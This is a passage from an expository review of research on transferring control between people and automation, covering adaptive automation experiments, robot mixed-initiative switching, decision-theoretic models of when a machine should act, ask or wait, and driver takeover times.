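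Mahadevan and colleagues recommend adding explicit controls to implicit techniques, for example to change the size of the area that a person's gaze reserves or to pause the rule while they look around. Their results would equally support adding some automatic help to a good explicit technique, since voice was as fast and much better liked. In either design, the person should not need to give a command for every block. With a pause control, they give one command before a stretch of careful work, and the robot can go back to choosing its own blocks afterwards.

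## Who should start the transfer

Adaptive automation changes its own share of the work, and its supporters want to spare a busy operator the decision. Supporters of adaptable automation want to keep the operator in charge, and they add that an operator who makes every change also knows about it. *What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) gives the aircraft autopilot as an example of adaptable automation, because the pilot can adjust it at any time.

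Definitions of an adaptive system vary. The psychologist Mark Scerbo calls a system truly adaptive only if both the user and the system can start a change. Most experiments have instead given the authority to one party at a time, which makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out shared authority, the arrangement many designers would choose.

### What it costs to ask for help

*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, reports two experiments that measured the burden of deciding when to transfer control. Students did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on cross hairs, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons, and watched four gauges for faults that the automation had failed to correct. Only the joystick task could switch between manual and automatic. Each experiment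 began with 40 students and ended with 36, after the researchers excluded those who could not do the tasks adequately.

In the first experiment, electrodes on the scalp measured how engaged the student was:

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Each term in the index is the strength of the brain's electrical activity in one of three frequency bands, of which beta is the highest. The software updated the index every two seconds and used it to switch the joystick task between manual and automatic. In the second experiment, the students chose when to automate the task. Pressing the space bar automated it for ten seconds, after which it became manual again.

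Half the students in each experiment had no influence on the automation. Each received the same schedule of switches as a student who did influence it, an arrangement called yoking. In the second experiment, both halves therefore got help at the same times, but only one half had to ask for it.

| | Error in fuel levels | Faults detected | Workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own brain activity switches | 160 | 87% | 59 |
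| Yoked to those students | 146 | 77% | 63 |
| Student presses the space bar | 183 | 89% | 73 |
| Yoked to those students | 128 | 82% | 61 |

The students with the space bar managed the fuel significantly worse than their yoked partners and reported a significantly higher workload. Bailey and colleagues explain that these students had a fourth job, monitoring their own performance and judging when they needed help. They found that the brain-based and space-bar groups differed significantly only in workload. These groups came from separate experiments, but the two yoked groups gave similar workload ratings, so the samples were probably alike.

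These results support Rouse's argument about overloaded operators. But requesting automation took extra effort in this experiment, because a student had to press the space bar six times to get a minute of automated tracking, whereas a pilot engages an autopilot once and leaves it on. Students who pressed more often also tracked worse and felt busier. Pressing may have been a burden, or students who were struggling may have pressed more.

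The first experiment gives less support to adaptive automation. Students whose own brain activity controlled the switching did no better at any of the three tasks than "yoked" students, whose switches followed someone else's brain activity. Bailey and colleagues had expected the brain-based system to improve performance, partly because Kaber and Riley (1999) had found that an adaptive system helped people with both their main task and a second monitoring task. The system may have helped students with more complacent attitudes to automation keep track of the other displays. Among the yoked students, the more complacent ones remembered fewer of the readings, but this gap did not appear among students with the working system.

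### Whether the machine picks good moments

A machine that changes the division of work without being asked needs to do so at the right times. Otherwise, a fixed schedule that the operator can learn might work just as well. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes simulator experiments at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in which one person supervised several drones and also analysed images. The software raised the level of automation for the image task when the person's performance fell and lowered it when the person was coping.

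When the software changed the level of automation, people did better on the image task and on other tasks than with a constant level. They also preferred the changing level and felt it reduced their workload. However, the software raised the level more often than it lowered it, so people spent much of their time at high levels, where they are more likely to become complacent. The researchers then made it easier for the level to go down than up. This kept people more involved, and they were still faster and more accurate than with a constant level.

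The improvement might have come from the change itself, since a task that changes from time to time may hold a person's attention better. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested this on 24 people by changing the level of automation according to performance for one group and at set times for the other. The groups' performance did not differ significantly. However, the first group experienced more changes, so timing was not the only difference between the groups, and a sample this small could miss a useful advantage. Still, neither this experiment nor the brain-based one found a benefit from the machine's timing. People seem to benefit more reliably from not having to make the decision than from having changes timed to when they need help.

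Another experiment in the drone series compared adaptive and adaptable control. Under adaptable control, people could set the automation level of the image task whenever they liked. They took slightly longer over the images than under adaptive control, but were slightly better at a separate task of detecting changes. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating may keep people alert to the unexpected. In the space-bar experiment, too, the students who asked for help detected more faults than their yoked partners, although that difference was not significant. Letting people decide may therefore slightly worsen their performance on the task they are managing but make them more aware of other events.

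Designers can reduce the number of commands a person must give by letting each one cover more work. In one Air Force design, a drone operator could call a "play", a spoken command that starts the planning of a series of automated tasks. Nineteen drone operators thought the approach promising, though they judged it only from a demonstration and storyboards. In *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation* (Brown, Folger and colleagues, 2021), 20 military officers fought a simulated forest fire with a partner who played the automation. As the partner became able to accept several tasks in one message, the officers handed over more tasks without sending more messages. Their workload stayed the same, perhaps because they still had to work out what to hand over. The partner's abilities always grew in the same order, so practice may explain some of the extra delegation.

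### Automation that reacts when the driver looks away

Drivers who are looking away from the road can't easily judge whether they need help, so distraction is a natural case for letting the car start the transfer. Which way control should pass is less obvious. The car could take over the steering because the driver is distracted, or hand it back to make the driver watch the road.

Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) tried both in *Adaptive automation: automatically (dis)engaging automation during visually distracted driving*. Their 31 drivers steered a simulated car that travelled at a constant 70 kilometres per hour. Six times during each drive, a beep told them to change the disc in a CD player beside the wheel, which required them to look at what they were doing. An eye tracker measured how long they looked away from the screen.

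In the backup condition, the driver steered until they had looked away for 1.5 seconds. The automation then overrode them and steered until they had looked at the screen for 4.5 seconds in total. In the forced condition, the automation normally steered but switched itself off when the driver looked away for 1.5 seconds, so the driver had to take over. In a third condition, the driver steered throughout. The distance and workload figures are medians.

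| | Driver steers throughout | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload | 47% | 32% | 47% |
| Drivers who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

The forced condition has the best average only because the automation steered 76 percent of the time. The largest distance is a better guide to safety. At the worst moment of a typical forced drive, the middle of the car was outside the five-metre lane.

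Some manufacturers' cars return control to drivers who fail to supervise the automation, partly to discourage them from relying on it too much. The simulator study tested something similar by forcing the steering on drivers who weren't looking. The threat did not work as intended. Drivers in the forced condition seemed to look away slightly more than drivers who had no automation at all.

The machine started the transfers in both conditions, but 22 drivers preferred one condition and only one driver preferred the other. The drivers were content for the machine to take the steering while they were busy, but disliked being given it then. People evidently do not object to every transfer a machine decides on. The French air traffic controllers, by contrast, disliked an allocation that relieved them of work, but they could not reverse it.

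The experiment's conditions favoured the backup in some ways. The backup's steering never failed, there was no other traffic, and drivers earned points for changing the CD well. Drivers also looked away more when they knew that the automation would step in, which is harmless only if the automation never fails. The forced condition had its own disadvantage, because the simulated wheels jumped to match the driver's steering wheel when control returned, and the steering wheel was not always centred.

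The drivers also could not turn on the automation themselves before reaching for the CD. This adaptable alternative might have worked well, since the beep gave them notice of the distraction. Three of the 13 drivers who left comments said they would rather change control manually.

### Drivers who start a transfer hold on harder

Who starts a transfer may also affect what the person does after it begins. *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving* (Maggi, Romano and Carsten, 2020) studied this with 16 drivers in a simulator. Before each transfer, the car drove itself for five minutes while the driver searched for arrows on a laptop. In some trials, a recorded voice asked the driver to take over. In others, the driver took over unprompted after completing 280 searches. Either way, the driver requested the steering by holding the wheel and pressing a button.

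Drivers took 5.0 seconds on average to request control after hearing the voice. When they stopped searching of their own accord, they took 9.5 seconds. They also held the wheel for 1.25 seconds longer before pressing the button when they started the transfer themselves. Maggi and colleagues think these drivers used the extra time to check the traffic and their own readiness. The drivers had no deadline, so these times measure how long drivers prefer to take, not how fast they can do it.

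After the driver pressed the button, the car sometimes kept guiding the steering strongly for 2 to 15 seconds to stay in its lane. Drivers who had started the transfer themselves resisted this guidance more. Their steering effort averaged 146 newton metres per second, compared with 100 when the car had started the transfer. With weaker guidance or none, the averages were 92 and 87, and the difference was not significant.

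Drivers therefore responded differently to the same guidance depending on who started the transfer. Maggi and colleagues suspect that drivers assume authority belongs to whoever started it. A driver who has just asked for the wheel expects to get it, while one who has been told to take it may assume that the car is still in charge. Half the drivers steered less steadily later on when the car had started the transfer but kept control for a while before releasing it. However, the drivers did not report any such assumption, and rated their own authority as high whatever the car was doing.

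Maggi and colleagues conclude that strong guidance should be used only in transfers that the car starts. That is reasonable, although the drivers in this experiment started a transfer because they were told to do so after the 280th search. A driver who takes the wheel because they dislike what the car is doing would probably push back even harder. The finding is also another reason to announce transfers. If people think responsibility lies with whoever started the transfer, a car that hands over the steering has to make clear when responsibility has moved.

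### Robots that either party can switch

In a mixed-initiative system, the person and the machine can each take control or give it up at any time. This seems to combine the advantages of adaptive and adaptable automation, but it also lets each party undo what the other has just done.

In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022), Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues studied the problem with a simulated robot searching a disaster site. A remote operator could drive the robot with a joystick or let it navigate by itself. An earlier program called EMICS, built by Manolis Chiou and colleagues, could also switch between these modes. EMICS compared the robot's speed with the speed a route planner would choose to reach the next destination. If the gap was large, it transferred control from the operator to the robot or the reverse,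 assuming the other could do better.

When the operator slows down to examine something, the robot no longer heads for its destination as fast as it could, so EMICS infers that the operator is driving poorly and turns on the autonomy. The operator takes the joystick back and slows down again, and EMICS intervenes again. Researchers call this cycle, in which the person and the machine keep overriding each other, a conflict for control. The cause here is the software's mistaken inference, since the operator slowed down on purpose.

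The newer program, HierEMICS, has two more sources of information. A webcam tracks the operator's head to judge whether they are attending to the screen. Another module estimates from the robot's path and direction where the operator means to go, and so whether they are exploring something. The program then applies a ranked list of rules, and the first that fits decides:

1. If the operator isn't attending, leave the autonomy on. If it is off, turn it on when the robot is moving or the operator wasn't exploring.
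2. If the operator is driving and exploring, leave them alone.
3. Otherwise, switch control only if the gap in speed is large and the robot isn't reversing.

Thirteen people used both programs, in an order that varied from person to person. The table gives the average per person. The figures for the operator's switches are the total minus the software's switches.

| | EMICS | HierEMICS |
|---|---|---|
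| Conflicts noted by the experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Collisions | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Switches started by the software | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| Switches started by the operator | 16.5 | 10.8 |
| Time to finish | 283 s | 272 s |

With EMICS, control switched between the operator and the software about every ten seconds. Eight of the 13 operators had collisions, which they tended to blame on conflicts for control, because the software kept taking over while they were trying to steer through tight spaces. With HierEMICS, only three operators had collisions. The paper gives a p-value of 0.23 for the collisions, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to 0.023, so the reduction appears to be significant. Completion time and workload did not change significantly.

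HierEMICS made about six fewer switches than EMICS, and operators also made about six fewer. We would expect this if operators had often switched to undo the software's changes. It also suggests a simpler remedy than a webcam and a model of the operator's intentions. EMICS could have waited for a while after an operator took control back, or required a larger gap in speed before acting. Panagopoulos and colleagues compared only the two programs, so we do not know how much of the improvement needed the extra information and how much came from intervening less often. They also did not include a condition in which only the operator could switch, which would have had no conflicts.

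### Consent, negotiation and veto

Other researchers have tried to settle these conflicts by requiring the parties to agree before a transfer. In a system for manufacturing in confined spaces, Owan and colleagues let either the person or the machine propose a change, which went ahead only if the other consented. Rothfuß, Chiou and colleagues had the operator and the software negotiate by making concessions over time. Requiring consent prevents either party from seizing control, but a refusal or a lack of response can block a necessary change. Negotiation can end a deadlock, but it takes time.

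Requiring consent also brings back some of the work that adaptive automation was supposed to remove. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* compares changes that the computer suggests with changes that it mandates. Its starting expectation was that mandated changes would suit the automation of analysis and decision making, while suggested changes would suit the automation of gathering information and carrying out actions. The French controllers' complaints suggest that mandated changes may be hardest to accept in analysis and decision making, where they are supposed to fit best, though the reasoning has some appeal.

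A veto is a compromise. Sheridan and Verplank's scale, in the version that Gao and colleagues reproduce, separates a computer that acts if the person approves (level 5) from one that gives the person a limited time to object and then acts (level 6). Both stop short of level 7, where the computer acts first. If the operator takes r seconds to reply and the veto period lasts w seconds, the delays are

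- with consent: r
- with a veto: at most w
- acting first: 0

Consent may be the quicker of the first two for an operator who has time to spare, since r could be one second. For an overloaded operator, r might be 12 seconds, or the reply might never come, but a veto period would still end after its set time, such as four seconds. Chu and Rouse's flashing symbol gave the student a veto period of this kind.

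However, a short veto period may give the operator no real say, for example if it lasts four seconds and they need six to notice the proposal, understand it and object. A longer period lets them object but brings back the delay. Acting first and letting the operator reverse the change avoids this trade-off, provided that the first few seconds of the machine's action do no lasting harm. It also requires that the software cannot immediately retake control, as EMICS could, because the operator would then have no way to make the reversal last.

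People differ in how much control they want over an automated system's decisions. When the drone operators could choose their own level of automation, the highly extraverted ones chose the level at which the software acted on its recommendation unless they vetoed it, and the less extraverted ones chose the level that required their consent. Ruff and Calhoun describe the correlation as very strong. A designer who gives every operator the same one of these two levels will therefore displease some of them.

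Whether people's preference for deciding harms their performance depends largely on how many decisions they have to make. Performance clearly suffered when students had to ask again every ten seconds. Deciding slowed the drone operators slightly on one task and may have sharpened their attention to another. Having a choice does not seem to improve performance in itself. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who could choose how much information the automation gave them used it no more accurately than people with a fixed setting.

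A veto is easier to justify by its effect on acceptance than by its effect on speed. The air traffic controllers in de Rooij's experiment mostly accepted an allocation they could reverse. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined experiments from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. It also reported that people's trust was healthier when they could see the changes and quickly override them, and that opaque or badly timed switching could erode trust.

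That is good evidence for letting operators reverse changes and for not making them approve each one. The claim that this saves time rests mostly on the arithmetic. None of these experiments compared consent, a veto and a machine that acted first on the same task, and none set a deadline after which the transfer would have been useless. The students in Bailey's experiment were busy, and the robot operators had a second task, but a delay of a few seconds was acceptable for all of them.

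## When there is too little time to ask

Researchers have used decision theory to work out what a machine should do when a late transfer of control would be useless or dangerous. The machine can act, ask first, or leave control where it is, and the best option is the one with the lowest expected loss.

### A break-even point for not asking

The simplest comparison is between acting at once and asking first. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. An exchange takes c seconds, and each second of delay costs d. The machine correctly infers whether control should pass with probability p, and a wrong transfer costs L. Asking costs d × c in delay. Not asking costs L whenever the machine is wrong. Implicit transfer is therefore better when

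d × c > (1 − p) × L

Suppose asking and getting an answer takes 4 seconds, and a wrong transfer does 20 units of harm. If each second of delay does 1 unit of harm, asking does 4, and the machine should act without asking only if its inferences are right more than 80 percent of the time. If each second does 3 units, the machine needs to be right only more than 40 percent of the time. Under enough time pressure, a machine should act without asking even if it is wrong more often than right.

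That changes if the person may not notice the transfer. Suppose this happens in 10 percent of implicit transfers and costs 30 each time. This adds 3 to the expected cost of every implicit transfer.

| Cost of a second's delay | Accuracy needed if the person always notices | Accuracy needed if 10% of transfers go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 40% | 55% |

When the penalty for each second of delay is below 0.75, the penalty for asking is below 3, so the machine should ask even if its inferences are never wrong. But it could avoid most of the extra penalty by announcing the transfer as it acts.

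Urgency can also lower p, because the machine has less evidence in an emergency, and its designers may not have tested anything like it. Suppose a machine is right 85 percent of the time in ordinary conditions, where each second of delay does 1 unit of harm, but only 50 percent of the time in an emergency, where each second does 3. If 10 percent of its transfers go unnoticed, it should ask in both cases. A designer who assumed it would still be 85 percent accurate in the emergency would wrongly let it act without asking.

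The model favors asking by assuming that the person always answers correctly. An overloaded person may answer wrongly or not at all. On the other hand, L may be higher in an emergency because there is less time to reverse a mistake. Dragan and Srinivasa's estimate for their aggressive robot is a break-even point of this kind, based on measurements instead of invented numbers.

### Doing nothing, asking and acting

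Horvitz (1999) applied similar reasoning in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* to LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut, which had been trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

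Each choice has two utilities, or values between 0 and 1. One applies if the user wants the help and the other if not. The expected utility of acting is

EU(act) = p × U(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(act, unwanted)

and the formulas for asking and doing nothing have the same form. Acting is usually the best choice if the user wants help and the worst if they don't. Asking falls in between both times, because it takes a moment of the user's attention but avoids a bad mistake. The program should therefore do nothing when p is low, ask when p is in the middle and act when p is high.

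To see where the thresholds come from, suppose that acting is worth 1 when wanted and 0 when unwanted, doing nothing is worth 0.2 and 1, and asking is worth 0.8 and 0.7. Doing nothing and asking are equally good when

0.2p + (1 − p) = 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.33. The same calculation for asking and acting gives 0.78.

Horvitz notes that failing to help may be worse for a user in a hurry, which lowers the threshold for acting instead of doing nothing. The effect is different when the program can also ask. The second row of the table lowers the utility of failing to help from 0.2 to 0. The third row also lowers the utility of asking to 0.4, whether or not the user wants help.

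| | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| User has time | p below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.78 | above 0.78 |
| Failing to help is worse | below 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.78 | above 0.78 |
| Asking is also more costly | below 0.50 | never | above 0.50 |

A greater need for help makes the program ask sooner, but the program acts on weaker evidence only when asking has a greater downside. In that case, it also does nothing between 0.27 and 0.50, where it used to ask. A machine that has too little time to ask will therefore withhold help in some cases where a question would have shown that the person wanted it.

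LookOut could also do less when its confidence was low. If it could not work out the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, a car that cannot yet determine whether the object ahead is a pedestrian could start braking gently before committing to an emergency stop. Such partial actions are useful under time pressure because they are easy to reverse and can start without waiting for a person to answer.

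Horvitz let users set the thresholds directly, so nobody had to calculate utilities. He also had LookOut delay its offers according to the length of the message, since people want to finish reading first. If the user ignored a question, the program's animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Dropping the question was harmless because the user could still open the calendar by hand, but it could do harm if other people were waiting for the decision.

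### Taking control back when nobody answers

Electric Elves was an office system that a research group at the University of Southern California used from June to December 2000. Each of the ten users had a software agent called Friday, which, among other things, told colleagues whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew best, but the other attendees might already be sitting in the meeting room while Friday waited for the user's answer.

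The first version of Friday learned from its user's earlier answers what to decide and when to ask, but once it had asked, it waited indefinitely. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes several failures. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. It also volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. In another case, a Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

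When a user did not reply within the time limit, Friday had to make decisions that it was bad at. Scerri and colleagues replaced the time limit with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences in which the agent can hand over a decision, gain time and take the decision back. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, and the agent decides if the human has not done so by then. HDHA means that the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting (D), gives the human more time and finally decides itself.

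The value of a decision at time t is Q(t) − W(t), where Q is the expected quality of the decision and W is the cost of having kept the team waiting. Let P(t) be the probability density of an answer at time t. If the agent asks the human and takes control back at time T, the expected utility is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_human(t) − W(t)] dt + Pr(no answer by T) × [Q_agent(T) − W(T)]

The integral covers answers that arrive in time, and the last term covers silence. If the agent postpones the meeting at time s by v minutes, at a price k, the cost of a decision at a later time t becomes

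W(s) + [W(t − v) − W(s − v)] + k

The team has already incurred a loss by waiting until s. The postponement adds another loss, after which losses from waiting build up as they would have v minutes earlier.

A time limit on waiting is not always useful. Suppose that the user's decision is worth 10 points and Friday's is worth 6, and that each minute of waiting loses 0.5 points. The user takes five minutes on average to answer, and the chance of an answer in the next minute is the same however long Friday has waited. The expected further wait is therefore always five minutes, which loses 2.5 points. The user's decision is worth 4 points more than Friday's, so Friday should keep waiting. If it was right to ask, it is right to keep waiting until something changes, such as the loss per minute or the chance of an answer. Scerri and colleagues derive a general form of this result.

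Waiting becomes more harmful once people have gathered in a room. Suppose that each minute after the first five carries a penalty of 2, and that Friday can extend the lower rate by five minutes for a penalty of 0.5. These illustrative numbers give the following results.

| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Friday decides at once | 6.0 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | 4.7 |
| Ask, then take control back after 5 minutes | 6.9 |
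| Ask, postpone after 5 minutes, take control back after 10 | 7.1 |

Scerri and colleagues' estimates vary widely with the situation. For a small meeting whose user was in the office, asking and then taking control back was worth 41.9, compared with 14.8 if Friday decided alone. Adding a postponement raised the value only to 42.05. For a large meeting whose user was away from the department, asking first was worth 14.6, no more than deciding alone, and adding a postponement reduced this to 7.7. The exact values depend on assuming that the penalty for waiting rises exponentially, but they show why one fixed rule had worked badly.

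The new Friday chose its actions with a Markov decision process, a method for planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain. Users could also forbid it from acting alone in certain situations, such as the last few minutes before a meeting. The system monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months, and Scerri and colleagues report that it never repeated the earlier catastrophic mistakes. This evidence is encouraging but not strong, because it comes from a before-and-after comparison in the researchers' own group. Some users also adapted to Friday by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case it decided they were late.

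One of their experiments suggests that urgency does not always favour acting without asking. As they raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday planned to ask more often at first, then less often. When the penalty was low, it could decide alone because its mistakes did little harm. Asking was most useful at moderate penalties, when mistakes mattered but there was still time for a reply. At high penalties, Friday could not risk getting no answer.

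Scerri and colleagues also calculated the best strategy for randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 possible decision makers, each including one agent that could decide instantly but less well than the others. Even when the harm from waiting rose quickly, the best strategy was usually to give the best decision maker a brief chance to answer and then take control back.

But the only downside of asking in these calculations is the time spent waiting for an answer. They leave out the attention a question takes from a busy person, which was Rouse's concern. Friday's working version did include a penalty for contacting the user, which was higher for a message to a mobile phone than for one on a computer screen.

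### Whether a message is worth the interruption

Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020), in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, gave more weight to the cost of interruption. Their planner, CommPlan, decides whether a robot should speak, when, and what it should say. In simplified notation, each message costs

a × b^(1 − t/h)

for the first h seconds after the previous message, where t is the time since that message. After h seconds the cost stays at its minimum, a. The researchers set a to 1, b to 15 and h to 3 seconds. A second message therefore costs 15 if it follows the first immediately, about 3.9 after a second and a half, and 1 after three seconds. A robot can afford one useful question under this formula but not a string of them.

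In a test of CommPlan, a person made sandwiches in a mock kitchen while a robot arm poured juice. The two could not work at the same spot at once. The robot could announce its next move, ask where the person was going or tell the person where to make the next sandwich. It had 0.3 seconds to choose each step, including whether to move, wait or speak. CommPlan assumed that the person would answer 90 percent of its questions and that 90 percent of the answers it heard would be true.

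Fifteen people worked with CommPlan, a silent robot, and a robot that followed handwritten rules. Under one rule, the robot asked where the person was going when no destination seemed at least 35 percent likely.

| | Silent | Handwritten rules | CommPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the robot | 0 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Time to finish | 95.4 s | 98.7 s | 88.4 s |
| Team score | −292 | −312 | −236 |

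CommPlan did significantly better than both the silent robot and the robot with handwritten rules on a score that penalised time and collisions, although the differences in completion time alone were not significant. The robot with handwritten rules sent almost as many messages as CommPlan but did no better than the silent one, so sending messages did not help in itself. However, CommPlan had the advantage of planning its movements and messages together, while the robot with handwritten rules chose its movements without accounting for its ability to communicate.

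CommPlan's penalty for communicating depends on how recently the robot spoke, so it would be the same whether the person is idle or struggling to keep up. A version for urgent work would also need an estimate of the person's workload, like the one that triggered help in Chu and Rouse's cockpit.

### An engine failure just before V1

An airline pilot whose engine fails during takeoff may not have time for even one question. The decision speed, V1, is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop and still have enough runway. Boldmethod's *Engine Failure On Takeoff*, an article for pilots, says that a crew that loses an engine after V1 continues the takeoff. If an aircraft is gaining 4 knots a second when an engine fails 6 knots below V1, the pilot has a second and a half to notice, decide and act. A pilot who starts braking later than that may run off the end of the runway.

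Inagaki's 1999 analysis of this decision considered both whether a choice was accurate and whether it came in time. Sheridan and Parasuraman's expected-value analysis compared people and automation only on accuracy. According to Parasuraman and Byrne (2002), Inagaki found that automation should have the task when the person cannot respond effectively within the time budget. He argued that authority should pass between the pilot and the machine as the situation changes, not that the machine should always decide.

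A simplified calculation, which does not use Inagaki's own equations, shows how such a conclusion can follow. When a warning of engine failure appears just before V1, let r be the probability that the pilot makes the right choice in time, and let M be the cost if not. Let q be the probability that the warning is genuine, and F the cost of stopping at high speed for no reason. If the machine always stops the aircraft when the warning appears, it makes a mistake only when the warning is false. It should therefore act unasked when

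(1 − q) × F < (1 − r) × M

Suppose that F is 50 and M is 100. Well below V1, the pilot might choose correctly in time in 98 percent of cases, so the machine should act only if more than 96 percent of warnings are genuine. Closer to V1, the pilot might choose correctly in time in only 60 percent of cases, and the machine should act if more than 20 percent are genuine. The machine is no better at detecting failures closer to V1, but it should get authority there because the pilot has run out of time.

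This depends on the machine stopping the aircraft immediately and correctly. It also assumes that the pilot cannot usefully supervise the stop, since a veto period would use up the same second and a half. Stopping is no longer the right response once the aircraft has passed V1, so the machine must also change its response at exactly that point.

False alarms can reverse the result, and they are a bigger problem because real failures are so rare. Suppose an engine fails in the critical seconds of one takeoff in 100,000, and the detector catches 99 percent of these failures. The table uses the same costs as before.

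| False warnings | Share of warnings that are genuine | Machine should act if the pilot's chance of choosing correctly in time is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 takeoffs | 9% | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 takeoffs | 91% | 95% |

Even if a detector gives a false warning only once in 10,000 takeoffs, ten out of eleven of its warnings would be false. With such a detector, the machine should act only if the pilot is likely to do little better than chance. With the better detector, the machine should act unless the pilot is almost certain to choose correctly in time.

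Designers can also help the pilot decide faster. In an experiment reported in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999), a display with a "Go" or "Abort" message worked better than a conventional warning. A conventional warning tells the pilot that an engine has failed, and the pilot must then work out what to do. The "Go" or "Abort" message removes that step, which should raise r and leave fewer situations where the machine must act alone.

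The pilot keeps formal authority under this arrangement, but with only a second and a half, the pilot must follow or reject the advice without checking it. If pilots nearly always follow it, the machine in effect makes the decision, and a false "Abort" could be almost as harmful as an automatic stop.

Designers of automation often follow the principle that a human must have final authority. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, argue that whether this is correct depends on the context. The takeoff case strongly supports their position, and the same reasoning supports systems that act by themselves to prevent a collision. But this reasoning justifies giving the machine authority only for a few seconds, over one choice, when the person would probably be too late.

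Giving the machine that authority may also make the pilot less attentive. In *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005), Inagaki warns that people who work with such machines can lose situation awareness and become complacent. A pilot who expects the aircraft to stop itself may watch the engines less closely, so a value of r measured in pilots without the system could be too high for pilots who have it. Lowering r to correct for this would make the calculation favour the machine even more, partly because of the machine's own effect on the pilot.

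### Estimates for a rare emergency

All these models need probabilities and costs, which are hardest to estimate for emergencies that leave no time to ask. Scerri and colleagues observed that their users took five minutes on average to answer at a computer and an hour on a handheld device, but such data are harder to collect for engine failures near V1. *Pilot decision making during a dual engine failure on take off* describes such events as rare but severe, and draws on interviews with eight experienced airline pilots. Interviews are a good way to learn how pilots think through a failure, but they cannot establish how often pilots respond in time.

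The false-alarm rate is no easier to measure. To be 95 percent confident that a detector gives fewer than one false warning in a million takeoffs, a manufacturer would need about three million takeoffs without a false warning. Engineers can test the parts separately and simulate failures, but the result depends on how realistic the simulations are.

Costs are also uncertain and partly a matter of judgement. In the break-even model, if each second of delay costs 3 and the person always notices the transfer, doubling the cost of a wrong transfer from 20 to 40 raises the required accuracy from 40 percent to 70 percent. Halving it to 10 removes the requirement. Unhelkar and colleagues found that the cost of communication became harder to specify as they gave the robot more things to say. They also chose the probabilities of an answer by rule of thumb and used the same values for every participant.

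Some errors in these estimates don't matter. Scerri and colleagues varied the main penalties in their model and found that small changes made little difference to Friday's behaviour near the values they had chosen, but altered it sharply at some other values. Designers of emergency systems can run the same test without knowing the true values. If the penalty for a wrong transfer in the break-even example could be anywhere from 10 to 40, a machine that is right 75 percent of the time should act across the whole range.

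A machine that is right only half the time should act if the harm from a wrong transfer is 20 but ask if it is 40. More precise estimates may be impossible for a rare event, so the designer may do better to make a wrong transfer less harmful, for instance by having the machine start with an action the person can reverse.

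## Whether the person can take over in time

A person who is reading or playing a game when a machine gives them control needs time to recover, and a signal lets them start recovering. Most of the evidence on how long this takes comes from automated driving.

### From the alarm to steady driving

A driver who takes over has to notice the request, look at the road, understand the situation, act, and then settle into steady driving. The table gives rough times from several studies. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues used the first three to plan an experiment in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (2021).

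| Stage | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| Eyes on the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals, button pressed | 7–8 s |
| First glance at the mirror and instruments | 12–15 s |
| Watching the road ahead as much as in manual driving | at least 15 s |
| Stable control of the car | about 40 s |

Drivers get their hands on the wheel several seconds before they have looked in the mirror. Reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex, and the time it takes hardly changes across situations, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026). In one experiment, researchers used drivers' eye movements to predict who would take over badly. The high-risk drivers reacted later and more often did the wrong thing, but they were physically ready to intervene as soon as everyone else. Hands on the wheel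 are therefore good evidence that a driver has noticed the request to take over, but they don't reliably show that the driver knows what is in the next lane.

Lu and colleagues measured how long people need to build a picture of the traffic. They showed 34 people video clips of a road, each lasting 1 to 20 seconds, and then had them place the surrounding cars on a plan. People judged the number of cars better after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds.

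In a second experiment, 32 people also had to say whether they would brake, swerve left, swerve right or do nothing. In some clips, the car ahead was slowing to a stop. Even after watching for nine seconds, people made the right decision in only 75 percent of the dangerous situations. When they had just one second, the hazard kept them from checking the rear-view mirror, which a driver needs to do before swerving.

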